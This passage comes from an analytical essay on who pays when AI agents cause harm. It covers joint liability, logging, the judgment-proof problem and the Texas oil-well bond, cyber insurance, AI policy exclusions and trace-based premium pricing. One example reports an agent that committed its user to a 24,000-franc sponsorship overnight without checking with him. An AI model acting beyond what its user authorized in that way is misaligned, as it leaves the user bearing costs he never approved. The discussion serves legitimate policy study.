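| By the risk each adds when the other is already burning (30 and 40 points) | 43% | 57% |

The economists Rizzo and Arnold proposed the second method in 1980, and later writers generally rejected it without agreeing on a replacement. The pricing loop in the section on the Flash Crash is an even harder case, because each shop's agent was harmless alone. The first method gives no answer here, and the other two make each shop liable for half the harm, even if one was far more careful than the other.

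### Would firms choose their partners with care?

Joint and several liability lets a victim collect without any of these calculations. In theory, it also makes firms careful about whom they deal with. Suppose a wealthy firm's agent trades with the agent of a small firm that has $1 million, and there is a 2% chance each year that the two will together cause a $10 million loss. A court would hold each firm half responsible. If each owes only its half, the wealthy firm pays $5 million, the small firm pays its $1 million, and the victim does not recover the other $4 million. Under joint liability, the wealthy firm pays that $4 million too. This adds $80,000 a year to its expected costs, so it should be willing to give up as much as $80,000 a year to deal with a partner that can pay its own half.

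Superfund gives some support to this theory. Because the current owner of a polluted site can be made to pay for its cleanup, buyers of commercial land began ordering environmental inspections before buying. Congress encouraged this in 1986 by protecting buyers who had made proper inquiries and found nothing. But many buyers avoided old industrial land altogether, even when it was only slightly polluted, so Congress widened the protection in 2002.

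A firm can choose its partners only if it knows who they are, and that is hard to know when agents pass work to other companies' agents. The firm could restrict its agent to a list of approved partners, or to marketplaces that require proof of insurance. That would make the agent safer but less useful, and would shut out small newcomers with no track record.

Where firms can't choose, joint liability mostly determines who pays. Claimants would sue the richest company in the chain, often the developer of a widely used model, and a small firm with little to lose would have no more reason to be careful than before. Joint liability also doesn't solve the problem of the fifty firms that each gained only $10,000 from a precaution worth $500,000. If all fifty can pay, contribution suits still leave each with a fiftieth of the loss. A judge could assign careless firms a larger share, but would then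 have to decide what care was reasonable.

### What logs could prove

Most proposals for dividing responsibility between firms' agents start with better records. Srinivasan wants a log entry at each handoff recording which agent acted, what instructions it received, what it produced and who built it. Some of the tools exist. The American standards agency NIST began work on identities for agents in February 2026, and the software project OpenTelemetry has published a common format for recording what agents do. Srinivasan argues that a law requiring companies to use them is still needed. Interface also recommends compulsory logs and agent IDs, combined with insurers that pay victims first, as in Britain's scheme for self-driving cars.

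The operator of a marketplace is well placed to keep these records because it sees both sides of every deal and usually has less reason than the traders to alter them. Since 2024, the European Union's Digital Services Act has required online marketplaces to collect the names and contact details of businesses before letting them sell, and a similar rule could require marketplaces to collect those details for the owners of agents. Such a system takes time to build. In 2012, after the Flash Crash, the SEC ordered the exchanges to create a single record of every order in the American stock market, but brokers began reporting to it only in 2020.

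Good logs would settle many ordinary disputes. Yao (2026), in *Acting with AI*, makes the log the main evidence for finding where an agent departed from what its user had authorized. In one example, a man asked an agent to arrange a speaking slot or meetings at the World Economic Forum in Davos, and overnight the agent agreed to a sponsorship costing 24,000 Swiss francs, about $31,000. The log would show what the man had asked for, what the agent promised and whether it checked with him.

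Mukherjee and Chang (2026), in *Operational Agency*, would draw a graph of how people, companies and AI systems influenced one another, and use evidence such as a system's safety features to divide blame among those who developed, adapted, deployed and used it. Such a graph can show that a message passed from one agent to another but, like the trading records of the Flash Crash, it cannot show what would have happened without that message. A firm that writes its own logs can also leave things out, though a court could catch some omissions by comparing them with the other side's logs.

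Even imperfect logs would be useful if the law penalized firms that had none. Ben-Shahar describes a proposal by Porat and Stein to hold liable the party that created the uncertainty about a harm's cause, or that could most easily have prevented that uncertainty. Superfund has a similar effect, because a defendant that can't show a basis for dividing the harm owes the whole bill. If the same rule applied to AI agents, only a firm with good records could reduce its bill to a share. Firms would then want to keep logs and to deal with others that do. But if a careful firm's logs limit its share to 9%, as the trial judge's arithmetic did for the railroads at Arvin, and the company responsible for the rest is bankrupt, the victim bears most of the loss.

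## Texas oil wells: firms that cannot pay and compulsory cover

Even when a court can work out exactly what share of a loss a company caused, the victim may get nothing because the company has no money. Superfund makes solvent companies cover the missing share. Texas instead passed a law in 2001 that required oil operators to put up a bond, a sum the state could draw on if they went out of business and left damage behind.

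### Why a firm with little to lose takes too little care

In *The Judgment Proof Problem*, Shavell (1986) calls a firm judgment-proof if it could not pay in full for the harm it might cause, so the term can apply to large companies as well as penniless ones. Suppose a firm with $5 million in assets has a 1% chance each year of causing $100 million of harm. Spending $100,000 a year would cut that chance to 0.5% and reduce expected harm by $500,000, so the precaution is well worth its cost. But the firm can't lose more than $5 million, so its own expected loss would fall only from $50,000 to $25,000. Because the precaution costs the firm more than the $25,000 it would save, the firm doesn't take it.

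A firm whose assets equal 5% of the harm gets only 5% of the benefit of being careful. Under strict liability, this firm would need $20 million in assets before the precaution paid for itself. Under negligence, $10 million would be enough if the court counts the precaution as due care, because taking it would then remove the firm's liability.

The firm may also stay in a business it ought to leave. Even with the precaution, the activity costs society $600,000 a year. If it earns the firm $300,000 a year, the firm carries on, because it expects to pay only $50,000.

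The firm also has little reason to insure voluntarily. A $100 million policy would cost at least $1 million a year, and 95% of the premium would go toward harm the firm would not otherwise have paid for. Shavell's model therefore predicts that firms with few assets will not insure unless the law requires it.

### What compulsory cover changes

If the law requires the firm to insure the full $100 million at a premium equal to the expected harm, the result depends on what the insurer can observe.

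| Situation | Firm's yearly cost without the precaution | Yearly cost with it | Does the firm buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| No cover | $50,000 | $125,000 | No |
| Full cover, and the insurer can check | $1 million | $600,000 | Yes |
| Full cover, and the insurer can't check | $1 million | $1.1 million | No |

An insurer that can check whether a firm takes the precaution halves the premium if it does, so the firm spends $100,000 to save $500,000. A firm that earns only $300,000 from the activity gives it up because even the halved premium is $500,000, and this is also the right result.

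An insurer that can't check whether a firm takes the precaution charges $1 million either way, and the moral hazard can then outweigh the benefit of cover. If the precaution cost only $20,000, an uninsured firm would buy it to save $25,000, but an insured firm would save nothing and skip it. Some firms would also close even though they were worth running. A firm that earned $800,000 a year couldn't afford the premium, although with the $100,000 precaution its activity would cost society only $600,000.

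Shavell expected insurers to verify equipment better than they judge conduct, such as how well a power company trains the staff of a nuclear plant. An AI agent's spending limit resembles equipment, and how attentively people watch the agent resembles staff training.

If insurers can't observe well enough how careful firms are, the law could instead require firms to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, found that this can work better than compulsory insurance because a firm's own money stays at risk, but it can also exclude people who should take part. Suppose an activity has a 10% chance of causing $100,000 of harm, however careful people are. It is worth $5,000 to most people and $15,000 to the rest, so only the second group should take part. An asset requirement would have to reach $50,000 to deter the first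 group, and it would also bar everyone in the second group who owned less. Compulsory insurance would cost $10,000, which would deter the first group and admit anyone in the second who could pay the premium.

### The Texas bond

An old oil well can leak oil and salty water into the ground unless someone plugs it with cement. Operators put this off, partly in case prices rise enough to make the well worth reopening (Marketplace, *Texas bill aims to prevent more orphan wells*, 2025). If the operator goes bankrupt first, the well becomes an orphan and the state usually has to plug it.

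Texas had thousands of operators, and four-fifths of them had revenue of less than about $1 million a year. *Essays on Environmental Policy in Energy Markets* (Boomhower, 2015) found that the smallest firms, which together produced a fifth of the state's oil and gas, had left almost all of the orphan wells and committed 95% of the violations of field rules. In 2001 and 2002, the state collected only $1.7 million of the $5.2 million in fines it had imposed for breaches of its oil and gas rules. The rest went uncollected mostly because the companies that owed it had gone out of business with no assets.

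Since 1991, Texas had required bonds from some operators, but those with clean records could pay $100 a year instead, and most did. The 2001 law ended that option. Operators needed a bond of $2 per foot of well depth, or a flat $25,000 for up to 10 wells, $50,000 for up to 99, and $250,000 for more. Nearly all bought their bonds from insurers or banks. A sound firm typically paid 1% to 2.5% of the bond's value a year, while a risky one could pay more than 15% and might have to pledge collateral. A $25,000 bond could therefore cost a sound firm about $500 a year and a risky one more than $3,750.

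Each operator had to comply when it next renewed its annual license, in a month that the Texas Railroad Commission, which regulates oil and gas, had fixed long before. Similar firms therefore came under the rule at different times between March 2002 and February 2003, which created a good natural experiment. *Drilling Like There's No Tomorrow* (Boomhower 2019) used these dates to measure the rule's effects. It compared departures from the industry among firms whose licenses came up just before and just after the start date. It also compared the output of firms that already had bonds with that of firms still waiting to come under the rule, in the same month.

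### Who left, and what happened to the wells

The rule raised the yearly chance that a firm would leave the industry by 5 to 7 percentage points, from about 10%, according to Boomhower's *Online Appendix for “Drilling Like There’s No Tomorrow”*. Among the smallest fifth of firms, 28% left during the year of the rollout, up from 17% the year before. Among the largest fifth, the rate stayed at 7%. Compared with firms that stayed, those that left had committed 42% more environmental violations per well and were more than twice as likely to face plugging costs above two years' revenue, according to an earlier version of the study in Boomhower's dissertation.

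Among the smallest 80% of firms, those that stayed cut their output by about 5%, while the largest firms did not change theirs. Small firms also sold many of their better leases. Most of the production moved to larger firms with better records, and some high-cost production stopped.

The environmental results were larger. Firms leaving the industry abandoned about 16 wells a month before the rule and about 3 a month after it. Adjusted for the number of leases, orphan wells fell by 65% and violations of the water protection rules by 25%. Blowouts, in which drillers lose control of the pressure in a well, fell by 66% to 69% per active drilling rig. Violations fell clearly among small drillers but showed no meaningful change among large ones, according to the American Economic Association's *Risky business* (2019). This difference makes an industry-wide change a less likely explanation.

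The evidence on environmental damage is weaker than the evidence on departures. Blowouts and violations are rare, so Boomhower had to compare several years before and after the law, and anything else that changed around 2001 could explain part of the difference. The other Texas rules that changed in those years were mostly procedural. But with Louisiana as a comparison, the estimated drop in blowouts was 51% rather than 66%, with a wide margin of error. Violations and blowouts had also begun to fall by the time the legislature passed the law in June 2001, months before anyone needed the new bond. Boomhower suggests that operators were improving their records to get cheaper bonds, which is plausible but hard to prove.

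In the 2015 version, violations fell by 19% overall and by 16% among the firms that stayed. These rough estimates suggest that the bond removed the worst firms and made the remaining ones more careful.

Plugging is also unusually easy to insure. Every operator knew its wells would need it, the regulator knew roughly what it cost, and an inspector could see whether a well was plugged. The insurer could also demand its money back from the operator, which an ordinary liability insurer can't do, so the operator still had its own assets at stake. The Texas results are good evidence that compulsory cover works when the precaution is visible, but much weaker evidence about whether insurers could price a harm nobody has foreseen.

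### When the bond is too small

Boomhower very roughly estimated the damage from an orphan well at $120,000, mostly from the risk to groundwater. Texas required a bond of only $6,600 for a well of average depth. The bond did not need to equal the damage, because plugging a well prevents most of it, but it did need to cover the cost of plugging.

In most places, the bonds required of operators have not covered the cost of plugging their wells. Plugging a well now typically costs between $20,000 and $180,000, according to NBER's *Asset Transfers and End-of-Life Management of Oil and Gas Wells*. Under Texas's 2001 formula, an operator with 200 wells needed a bond of $250,000, or $1,250 a well, but plugging them all would cost $4 million even at $20,000 each. Environment Texas' *A Cleaner Path for Oil in Texas* (2020) found that bond money covered less than 16% of what the state spent on plugging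 in fiscal 2015. *Managing Environmental Liability* found that the required bonds could not pay for plugging an average orphan well in 11 of the 13 states it examined. Cowan's *Liability for Texas orphan wells soars* (2026) reports that the bill for cleaning up Texas's orphan wells had reached a record $202 million by May 2026.

The federal government made the same mistake on its own land, leaving its minimum bonds at $10,000 for a lease and $25,000 for all of a company's wells in a state until a new rule raised them to $150,000 and $500,000, according to ProPublica's *Oil companies must set aside more money to plug wells*. The rule also requires an adjustment for inflation every ten years. At the end of 2021, federal and tribal land had at least 15,913 known orphan wells, according to an estimate quoted in Taxpayers for Common Sense's *Federal Oil and Gas Bonding* (2026).

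A low limit weakens the insurer's incentive to prevent harm as well as the operator's. An insurer that can lose at most $250,000 has no financial reason to prevent the rest of a $4 million loss. A law requiring every deployer of AI agents to carry $1 million of cover would have the same flaw if the agents could do much more damage than that. The right amount of cover would probably also change faster than the cost of plugging a well does.

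### How firms escape

A company can limit what it might have to pay for harm by putting its risky work into a subsidiary with few assets, since courts rarely make a parent company pay its subsidiary's debts. In Texas, 1,175 of the 10,489 operators that Boomhower studied had registered links to another operator, but treating each linked group as one firm barely changed the results.

A company can also pass the risk to a poorer firm by contract. In *Cutting Costs or Cutting Corners*, Armitage, Boomhower and Hausman followed oil and gas wells as they changed hands. Wells that earn little are especially likely to go to firms with lower revenue. After the transfer, the wells produce about as much as before, but their new owners are less likely to plug them. According to the Ford School of Public Policy's *Large, profitable oil and gas companies pass environmental risks* (2026), the data came from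 four states including Texas, so a bond rule has not prevented these transfers. Some of the sales may also save money, since a small operator may run an old well more cheaply.

When harms take years to appear, a company can pay out its money and close before then. It can also borrow against everything it owns, so that lenders collect before victims do. To guard against this, Texas ranks its cleanup claims ahead of secured lenders, but that helps little if the company has no assets left. Regulators may be "first in line when there is nothing there", as one researcher put it in DeSmog's *With Bankruptcies Mounting, Faltering Oil and Gas Firms*.

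When a firm cannot pay for the harm it causes, the law can extend liability to a connected party, such as its parent company, its lender or the contractor that hired it. Shavell compares this to compulsory insurance because it puts a richer party's money at risk. Like an insurer, that party can insist on more care only if it can see what the firm is doing.

Firms could avoid liability in all these ways more easily with software. A bankrupt oil operator leaves behind a well with its name on the records, but a deployer could set up a company, run agents on rented computers and dissolve the company within weeks. The law would therefore have to require proof of cover before the agents start work, as Texas did when it renewed licenses. Running an AI agent generally needs no license, so the check would have to be done by a business that the agent depends on, such as a marketplace, a payment company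 or a cloud provider.

### Which AI companies could pay?

The largest AI developers have raised tens of billions of dollars from investors, and in 2025 Anthropic agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle authors' claims over pirated books. A company of that size can pay for a $100 million accident, so liability still gives it a financial reason to prevent ordinary losses.

A catastrophic loss can exceed even a large developer's assets. Suppose a developer has $50 billion and a failure could do $1 trillion of harm. A precaution that cuts the annual chance of failure by a tenth of a percentage point saves society an expected $1 billion a year but saves the developer only $50 million. If the precaution costs $500 million a year, the developer won't buy it. The developer is as judgment-proof, in Shavell's sense, as the firm with $5 million, because each has assets equal to 5% of the harm it could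 cause.

Some people think this matters less than it seems, because the developer would still buy any precaution worth more than twenty times its cost. Basic measures, such as closing a known hole in a test environment, probably meet that standard. If the developer went bankrupt, its owners would also lose future profits, which may be worth far more than its current assets. But a high share price does not mean that a company could pay a $1 trillion claim. Much of an AI company's value consists of profits that investors expect later, and a disaster large enough to produce such a claim would probably eliminate those profits.

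In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) argues that frontier developers may take too little care for several reasons besides an inability to pay damages. These include a race for market share, overconfident founders and the hope of a government rescue, all of which can affect companies with plenty of money. Trout concludes that insurance could help most with catastrophic accidents to outsiders, because customers already punish companies whose products fail them. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has an interest in that conclusion but did not fund the research. Nuclear law has had to settle how to pay for losses beyond any company's assets.

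Small deployers are more like the Texas operators. A shop with $50,000 in the bank whose agent causes a $1 million loss can pay 5% of it, and most individuals could pay no more. If they use a model that runs on the developer's computers, the law could make the developer pay the rest, because the developer can watch how customers use the model and cut them off. The developer can do neither once a model has been downloaded. Making the developer liable in that case would discourage it from releasing the model, which may or may not be desirable, but would not make any particular user more careful.

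### Small firms and the insurer's veto

Critics object that compulsory cover favors large companies. In 2002, a newspaper column in Midland, Texas, warned that the bond could drive thousands of "Mom and Pop operators" out of business. Small firms did leave in large numbers. The study's evidence suggests that many had survived only because other people paid for their damage, and if so, their departure was an improvement. But bond prices also include the insurer's expenses and the cost of any collateral, and Boomhower acknowledges that these costs could push out some firms whose work was worth more than the harm it did.

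In Shavell's model, requiring full cover does not exclude any firm that should stay in the market, provided that firms can borrow against their expected profits and insurers can see what precautions they take. If either condition fails, the best requirement may be well below the full harm. Many AI start-ups can raise money, but insurers may not be able to see their precautions. An insurer that can't tell a careful newcomer from a careless one will charge both a high price or refuse to cover either, while an established developer can show it years of records.

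If cover were compulsory, an insurer's refusal would act as a ban. A regulator that turns down an application usually has to give reasons and defend them in court, while a private insurer can generally just decline. But the power to refuse is one of the main ways insurers make their customers careful. A law that forced them to accept everyone at a fixed price would prevent these bans but remove that pressure.

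Trout proposes a compulsory scheme for catastrophic risks only, in which one specialized insurer, ideally owned by the developers it covers, would insure a few major companies. The scheme would bar pure captives, which are insurers owned by the one company they insure and so leave the risk with it. Covering only major companies would spare small firms the cost of insurance, but it would do nothing about small deployers that can't pay for the harm they cause. A new company that grew large enough to need the cover would have to buy it from an insurer owned by its competitors.

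If insurers refuse to cover a firm, the state can make them share the risk through a pool, as American states already do for drivers whom no car insurer would choose. The state can also accept a deposit in place of insurance, as Texas did. Few operators chose to make a deposit, even though most needed no more than $50,000. An AI start-up would already have to be a large company to deposit $100 million.

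## Cyber insurance and cover for AI agents: can insurers do the predicting?

A law that requires AI companies to carry insurance shifts much of the forecasting to insurers. The Texas bond worked partly because insurers and banks could tell a sound oil operator from a risky one and charge accordingly. To do the same for AI agents, an insurer would have to predict which deployers' agents are likely to do harm, and charge less to deployers that take sensible precautions. Insurers have spent more than twenty years on a similar problem, predicting losses from hacking and data theft.

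### Insurers as private regulators

Ben-Shahar and Logue (2012), in *Outsourcing Regulation*, argue that insurers can sometimes set and enforce safety standards better than governments do. A shorter version, the Cato Institute's *How Insurance Substitutes Regulation*, explains that insurers profit from doing this well, while officials do not earn more when they regulate well. An insurer pays for its customers' accidents, so it has a reason to learn which precautions work. If it finds a cheap one, it can cut its prices and win business from its rivals.

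Before selling a policy to the company with the purchasing agent, an insurer asks it to describe the agent, its permissions and its past failures, and may send an engineer to inspect the agent. The company could halve its risk by installing a check that costs $60,000, so the insurer quotes a yearly price about $100,000 lower with the check than without it. The insurer only has to price the check's effect on risk, whereas a regulator has to decide whether every company should install it. A company that would have to spend $150,000 to install the same check can sensibly go without it.

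The insurer can also refuse to cover a company that has no check, or make a spending limit a condition of the policy. It can require the company to pay the first part of any loss, so that the company still has money at stake. After a loss, the insurer investigates, and it can cancel the policy and refuse to pay if the company lied on its application. This threat costs the insurer little, because it has to closely examine only the few customers who make claims.

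Insurers can also encourage precautions that mostly benefit other people. Ben-Shahar and Logue's example is LoJack, a hidden transmitter that helps the police find a stolen car. Thieves can't tell which cars have one, so it protects every car owner a little, and car insurers often give a 20% discount for it. For the fifty firms in the section on the Flash Crash, too, each firm's precaution mostly benefited the others. An insurer that covered all fifty would gain the full benefit of every precaution, so it would have a strong reason to insist on them. If each firm had a different insurer, no insurer would gain enough to ask for them.

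The law professors Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz replied in 2022 that most of these tools only offset harm that insurance itself causes. Suppose an uninsured firm causes an expected $120,000 of harm a year. Once insured, it takes less care, and the expected harm rises to $180,000. The insurer's inspections and conditions then bring it down to $140,000. The insurer has prevented $40,000 of harm, but the firm is still expected to cause $20,000 more harm a year than it would without insurance.

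Competition can also discourage insurers from making their customers safer, because an insurer that pays for a safety improvement may then lose the customer to a rival that didn't pay for it and can charge less. Trout, who works for an AI insurer, accepts that insurance can fail in this way and reviews evidence on both sides. In studies of pollution insurance, cover for small, frequent spills sometimes made firms more careless, while cover for large ones, such as leaks from storage tanks, seems to have reduced harm.

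Judgment-proof firms, which can't pay for all the harm they cause, already tend to take less care, so moral hazard is less of a concern with them. Insurance could therefore improve the conduct of small oil operators even if it made a careful, wealthy company slightly less careful.

### What happened in cyber insurance

In 2002, California passed a law requiring companies to tell people when someone had stolen their personal information. The notices led to lawsuits, and insurers began selling policies to cover the cost. *Why Liability and Insurance Won't Save AI* (Schwarcz and Wolff, 2025) cites a 2015 study that put a company's average legal costs after a breach at $1.07 million, compared with $170,000 for sending the notices.

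In 2012, the US Department of Homeland Security brought experts together to find out what was holding back the cyber insurance market. Officials and companies expected insurers to learn from claims which defenses worked and to offer discounts for them, as fire insurers do for sprinklers. Insurers could also revise their requirements every year, while a regulation might take many years to pass.

The market did grow, but Schwarcz (who co-wrote the 2022 reply with Abraham) and Wolff argue that it did little to make computers more secure. Insurers rarely tested a customer's systems in depth and relied instead on long questionnaires. These asked, for example, whether the company used multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity such as a code sent to a phone. A company could honestly answer yes even if it had forgotten to turn it on for some old accounts.

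Because insurers learned so little from the answers, most set premiums by a company's revenue and industry. Under that system, better security doesn't lower a company's premium.

Insurers also lacked data. Most victims of hacking had no duty to report it and preferred to keep quiet, and hackers changed their methods as defenses improved. When ransomware claims jumped in 2019 and 2020, insurers were unprepared, and they doubled or tripled many customers' premiums, according to Schwarcz and Wolff (2025), in *The Limits of Regulating AI Safety Through Liability and Insurance*. (In a ransomware attack, hackers lock a company's files and demand payment to release them.)

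Insurers caused some of the gaps in the data themselves. After a breach, the insurer often provides lawyers to oversee the investigation. Those lawyers sometimes prefer not to record which safeguards the company had in place, since the people suing it might obtain the record. This protects the insurer from a larger claim but leaves it without the information it needs to learn which safeguards work. A liability insurer could have the same reason to want fewer logs of what AI agents do.

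Insurers deserve some credit for the spread of multi-factor authentication. Tech Policy Press' *Why Insurers May Unwittingly Become AI Safety Champions* credits their nervousness in the 2010s with making it standard. Schwarcz and Wolff agree that many insurers require it, but add that insurers often lack good evidence about which defenses prevent the most harm. The example fits Shavell's expectation that insurers can verify equipment more easily than conduct. It is also hard to know how many companies would have adopted multi-factor authentication anyway.

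Insurers have been much better at predicting their total losses. By Trout's figures, American cyber insurers paid out 32.4% of their premium income in 2017, below the typical target of 40% to 60%, even though there were two major global attacks that year. The business has been reliably profitable apart from a surge in losses in 2020 and 2021, which Trout attributes to the pandemic and the move to remote work. An insurer can therefore stay solvent without knowing which of its customers are careful. But the argument for liability depends on insurers knowing this, because a company will buy the $60,000 check only if doing so lowers its own premium.

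Crude premiums still have some effect. A premium based on revenue makes it more expensive for a company to grow a risky business, even if it does not reward the company for taking care. Trout thinks this could be valuable in AI, where competition may push companies to release products too widely and too soon.

### NotPetya and the war exclusions

In June 2017, malware called NotPetya spread from an update to a Ukrainian tax program to companies around the world. Western governments later blamed the Russian military. Trout puts the insured losses at $3 billion. The drug company Merck alone claimed $1.4 billion under property policies that covered damage to its data and computers.

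Merck's insurers refused to pay because the policies excluded losses from hostile or warlike acts by a government. A New Jersey court sided with Merck in 2021, and an appeals court agreed in 2023. The judges held that the exclusion was meant for military action and did not extend to an attack that reached a drug company through its accounting software. Merck settled with the remaining insurers in January 2024, before the state's highest court ruled. The food company Mondelez settled a similar dispute with its insurer, Zurich, in 2022.

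The insurers in these cases had not priced the risk, because they had sold property cover without considering that a foreign army might destroy a drug company's computers. Nearly half of the NotPetya total was Merck's claim, which fell on property insurers. This weakens Trout's argument that the low payouts of 2017 are a sign that cyber insurers had priced such attacks well.

Insurers responded by rewriting their policies. From March 2023, the Lloyd's of London insurance market required its members to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks from their cyber policies. That made it much clearer what a policy covered, but it left customers uninsured against some of the largest losses. A law that required cover for AI harms but let insurers choose the exclusions would probably have a similar result.

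Merck also waited six and a half years for a final settlement. A small business that had lost its savings to someone else's agents could not wait that long. Under Britain's rule for self-driving cars, the insurer pays the victim first and argues afterward. A similar rule for AI agents would protect the business much better, but only if the insurer's policy clearly covered the harm.

### AI exclusions

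Most business insurance policies sold before 2025 did not mention AI, and insurers and lawyers generally took them to cover it, which the industry calls silent cover. More than 90% of insurers' exposure to AI agents may be silent, according to a report by Trout's employer, the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), that Rosanes (2026) describes in *Insurers face hidden AI liability as agent risks multiply*. Researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI co-wrote the report. AIUC sells explicit AI cover, so it benefits from a high figure, but the figure fits what brokers have found. Silent cover also gives deployers a poor incentive, because the insurer would have to pay for harm from an agent it had never asked about or charged for.

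Insurers have begun to withdraw this cover. The Insurance Services Office (ISO), which writes standard wording for American insurers, issued a form, effective January 2026, that lets insurers exclude injuries and property damage caused by generative AI from general liability policies, the basic cover most businesses buy against claims by outsiders. *The Insurance Industry’s Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026), from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that more than 60 insurers applied to exclude AI in 2026. State regulators had approved over 80% of such requests by April.

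Insurers are now using the exclusions as well as asking for them. In August, *The AI clause that may already be on your contractor client's policy* (Rosanes, 2026) reported 2,369 records of generative AI exclusions in force, and no state-approved product to replace the lost cover. By September the ISO exclusion was on thousands of policies, according to *ISO's generative AI exclusion is already on thousands of CGL policies* (Rosanes, 2026). ISO has also confirmed it is drafting exclusions for AI agents.

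Some AI exclusions are worded very broadly. The insurer W.R. Berkley proposed to exclude any claim involving "any actual or alleged use" of AI. Under that wording, a shop's insurance might not cover a customer's fall if the customer alleged that an AI system had scheduled the floor cleaning. John Doyle, chief executive of the insurance broker Marsh, warned in October that broad exclusions could create "real confusion and uncertainty" (Saini, 2026, *Broad AI Exclusions in Insurance Policies Could Create Uncertainty, Marsh CEO Says*).

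An exclusion can make a deployer more careful, because the deployer must then pay for the harm. But this works only if the deployer has money and knows it has lost its cover. Many deployers also can't pass the loss back to the developer. OpenAI's standard business terms limit what it owes a customer to the fees that customer paid in the previous twelve months, and other developers offer similar terms. A shop that paid $5,000 in fees over that period and lost $1 million through a faulty agent could recover at most $5,000. The main exception is copyright and similar claims, which the large developers agree to cover.

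A policy that doesn't mention AI may still not cover what an agent does if it defines a "user" as an employee or contractor. After the Hugging Face break-in, a group of about 700 corporate security chiefs contributed to advice that companies should check this definition. The company that built an agent and the company that deployed it are also likely to blame each other, which gives both insurers a reason to delay payment.

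### The new specialist policies

A few insurers offer explicit AI cover, and some set conditions of the kind that Ben-Shahar and Logue describe. Munich Re's aiSure, on sale since 2018, is the clearest example. The insurer examines a particular AI system, agrees an error rate with the customer, and pays if the system performs worse than that. The insurer CFC has included explicit AI cover in seven kinds of policy since June 2026. Beazley's underwriters ask customers how they manage their AI before offering cover.

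Armilla sells up to $25 million of cover per customer for errors, poor performance and breaches of regulations. AIUC, which certifies and insures AI agents, offers up to $50 million. These limits are large for a small deployer but small compared with the $1.5 billion that Anthropic agreed to pay in its book piracy settlement. OpenAI had reportedly secured up to $300 million of cover for new AI risks by October 2025.

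Insurers find it easiest to cover customers that control their own systems. In 2024 the insurer AXA XL added cover to its cyber policy for companies that develop or run their own generative models, but not for those that use a service such as ChatGPT. An underwriter can ask the first kind of company how it tested its model. A company that uses another firm's model can't answer that question, and neither can its insurer. This makes harms from interacting agents harder to insure, because most deployers use other firms' models and know even less about the agents that theirs interact with.

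Insurers use nine tests, devised by the Swiss Re actuary Baruch Berliner, to decide whether they can cover a risk. In 2025, the Geneva Association, the industry's research body, found that generative AI failed three of them outright, including those on the size of the largest possible loss and on how much insurers know about what their customers do. In the association's survey of 600 corporate insurance buyers in six countries, more than 90% wanted cover for AI risks, and over two-thirds would pay at least 10% more for it. The shortage of cover is therefore mostly due to limited supply.

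### Pricing an agent from its activity records

Agents keep much better records than people do, and insurers could use those records. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (Xu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) proposes charging for each task based on the agent's trace, the log of every action it took.

Software sorts each action into a type, such as reading, writing, deleting or moving money, and gives it five scores: how hard it would be to undo, how much it could damage, how uncertain it is, how late in the task it comes, and how clearly any loss could be traced to it. The software multiplies the total by the first score, so an action that changes nothing, such as reading a file, counts as harmless. It then combines the average for the whole task with the average for the riskiest actions and converts the result into a chance of a claim.

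The insurer's expected payout is then

*p* · *v* · (1 − *r*) · min(*S* − *D*, *C*),

where *p* is the chance of a claim, *v* is how clearly the log ties the loss to the agent, *r* is the share of the loss that the customer keeps, *S* is the loss, *D* is the amount the customer pays first, and *C* is the most the insurer will pay. Suppose a task has a 2% chance of causing a $300,000 loss, the customer pays the first $50,000 and 10% of the rest, the limit is $200,000, and *v* is 0.8. The expected payout is $2,880. The premium adds a margin, plus a charge for the worst 5% of outcomes.

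Xu and colleagues tested the method on 25,000 simulated tasks. When they charged every customer the same price for the same AI product, the price missed the expected loss by an average of $17,700 per task. When they used the trace and the customer's details to set the price, the average error fell to $569. Under the flat price, low-risk customers overpaid by $17,000 to $20,000 per task, and some financial firms underpaid by up to $55,000. Experts who reviewed 300 of the loss estimates accepted 295 without changes.

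The researchers also used the scores to prevent losses. Their system sent an action to a human reviewer or a sealed test environment whenever the expected saving exceeded the cost. On 1,000 real records of coding agents at work, this cut the average of the worst 5% of losses by 72%. Accurate prices alone didn't cut those losses, because a premium only moves them to the insurer.

These results show that the records contain useful information, but not that an insurer could predict real claims. AI agents have no claims history yet, so the researchers generated the dollar losses with their own rules and simulations. The $569 error therefore measures how well the method recovers losses that the researchers largely defined themselves. The results against real outcomes were more modest. On 5,000 coding tasks, the score rated a failed task as riskier than a successful one about 64% of the time, compared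 with 50% for guessing. A neural network trained on the same records reached 68%, but an insurer would struggle to explain its scores to a customer who disputed them.

The method also works only for an agent with a fixed job and limited permissions, probably including one that buys office supplies, because an insurer can't compare one general-purpose agent's history with another's. Even then, the score covers only one agent's actions. The high-frequency traders in the Flash Crash behaved much as they had on the previous three days, so records of their own actions would have looked normal while the market collapsed. When several agents cause a loss together, the log links the loss less clearly to any one of them, which lowers *v* and therefore the premium. The insurer would charge less because it expected to pay fewer claims, even if the harm was just as large.

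### Why a bigger pool may not help

Insurance normally becomes safer for the insurer as it sells more policies. Suppose each customer has a 1% chance each year of losing $100,000, independently of the others. The expected payout is $1,000 per policy each year, and with enough customers the insurer can be almost certain that its average payout will be close to that.

Now suppose all the customers use the same AI model. In 99 years out of 100 nothing changes, but in the remaining year the model fails and half of them lose $100,000 at once. The average payout rises only to $1,490 per policy, but the risk no longer disappears as the insurer grows. The table shows the standard deviation of the insurer's average payout, which measures how much that payout typically differs from the expected amount.

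| Number of policies | If losses are independent | If one shared model can fail |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | $995 | $5,000 |
| 10,000 | $100 | $4,880 |
| 1,000,000 | $10 | $4,880 |

Xu and colleagues prove the general result. With enough policies, the variance of the average payout approaches

*q*(1 − *q*)(*M* − *m*)²,

where *q* is the chance of a shared failure, *M* is the average payout per policy in a year with one, and *m* is the average in an ordinary year. The number of policies does not appear in the formula. In the example, an insurer with 10,000 customers would collect $14.9 million a year and owe about $500 million when the model failed, or more than 33 years of premiums. It could survive only by holding a huge reserve, buying reinsurance (insurance for insurers), or limiting what it would pay.

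Insurers can sometimes cover a failure that affects many customers at once. In July 2024, a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed Windows computers around the world. Estimates of the insured loss ranged from $400 million to $1.5 billion, and early reports found no large rise in premiums afterward. But the policies paid for only part of the damage, because cyber insurers had already limited their cover for such losses.

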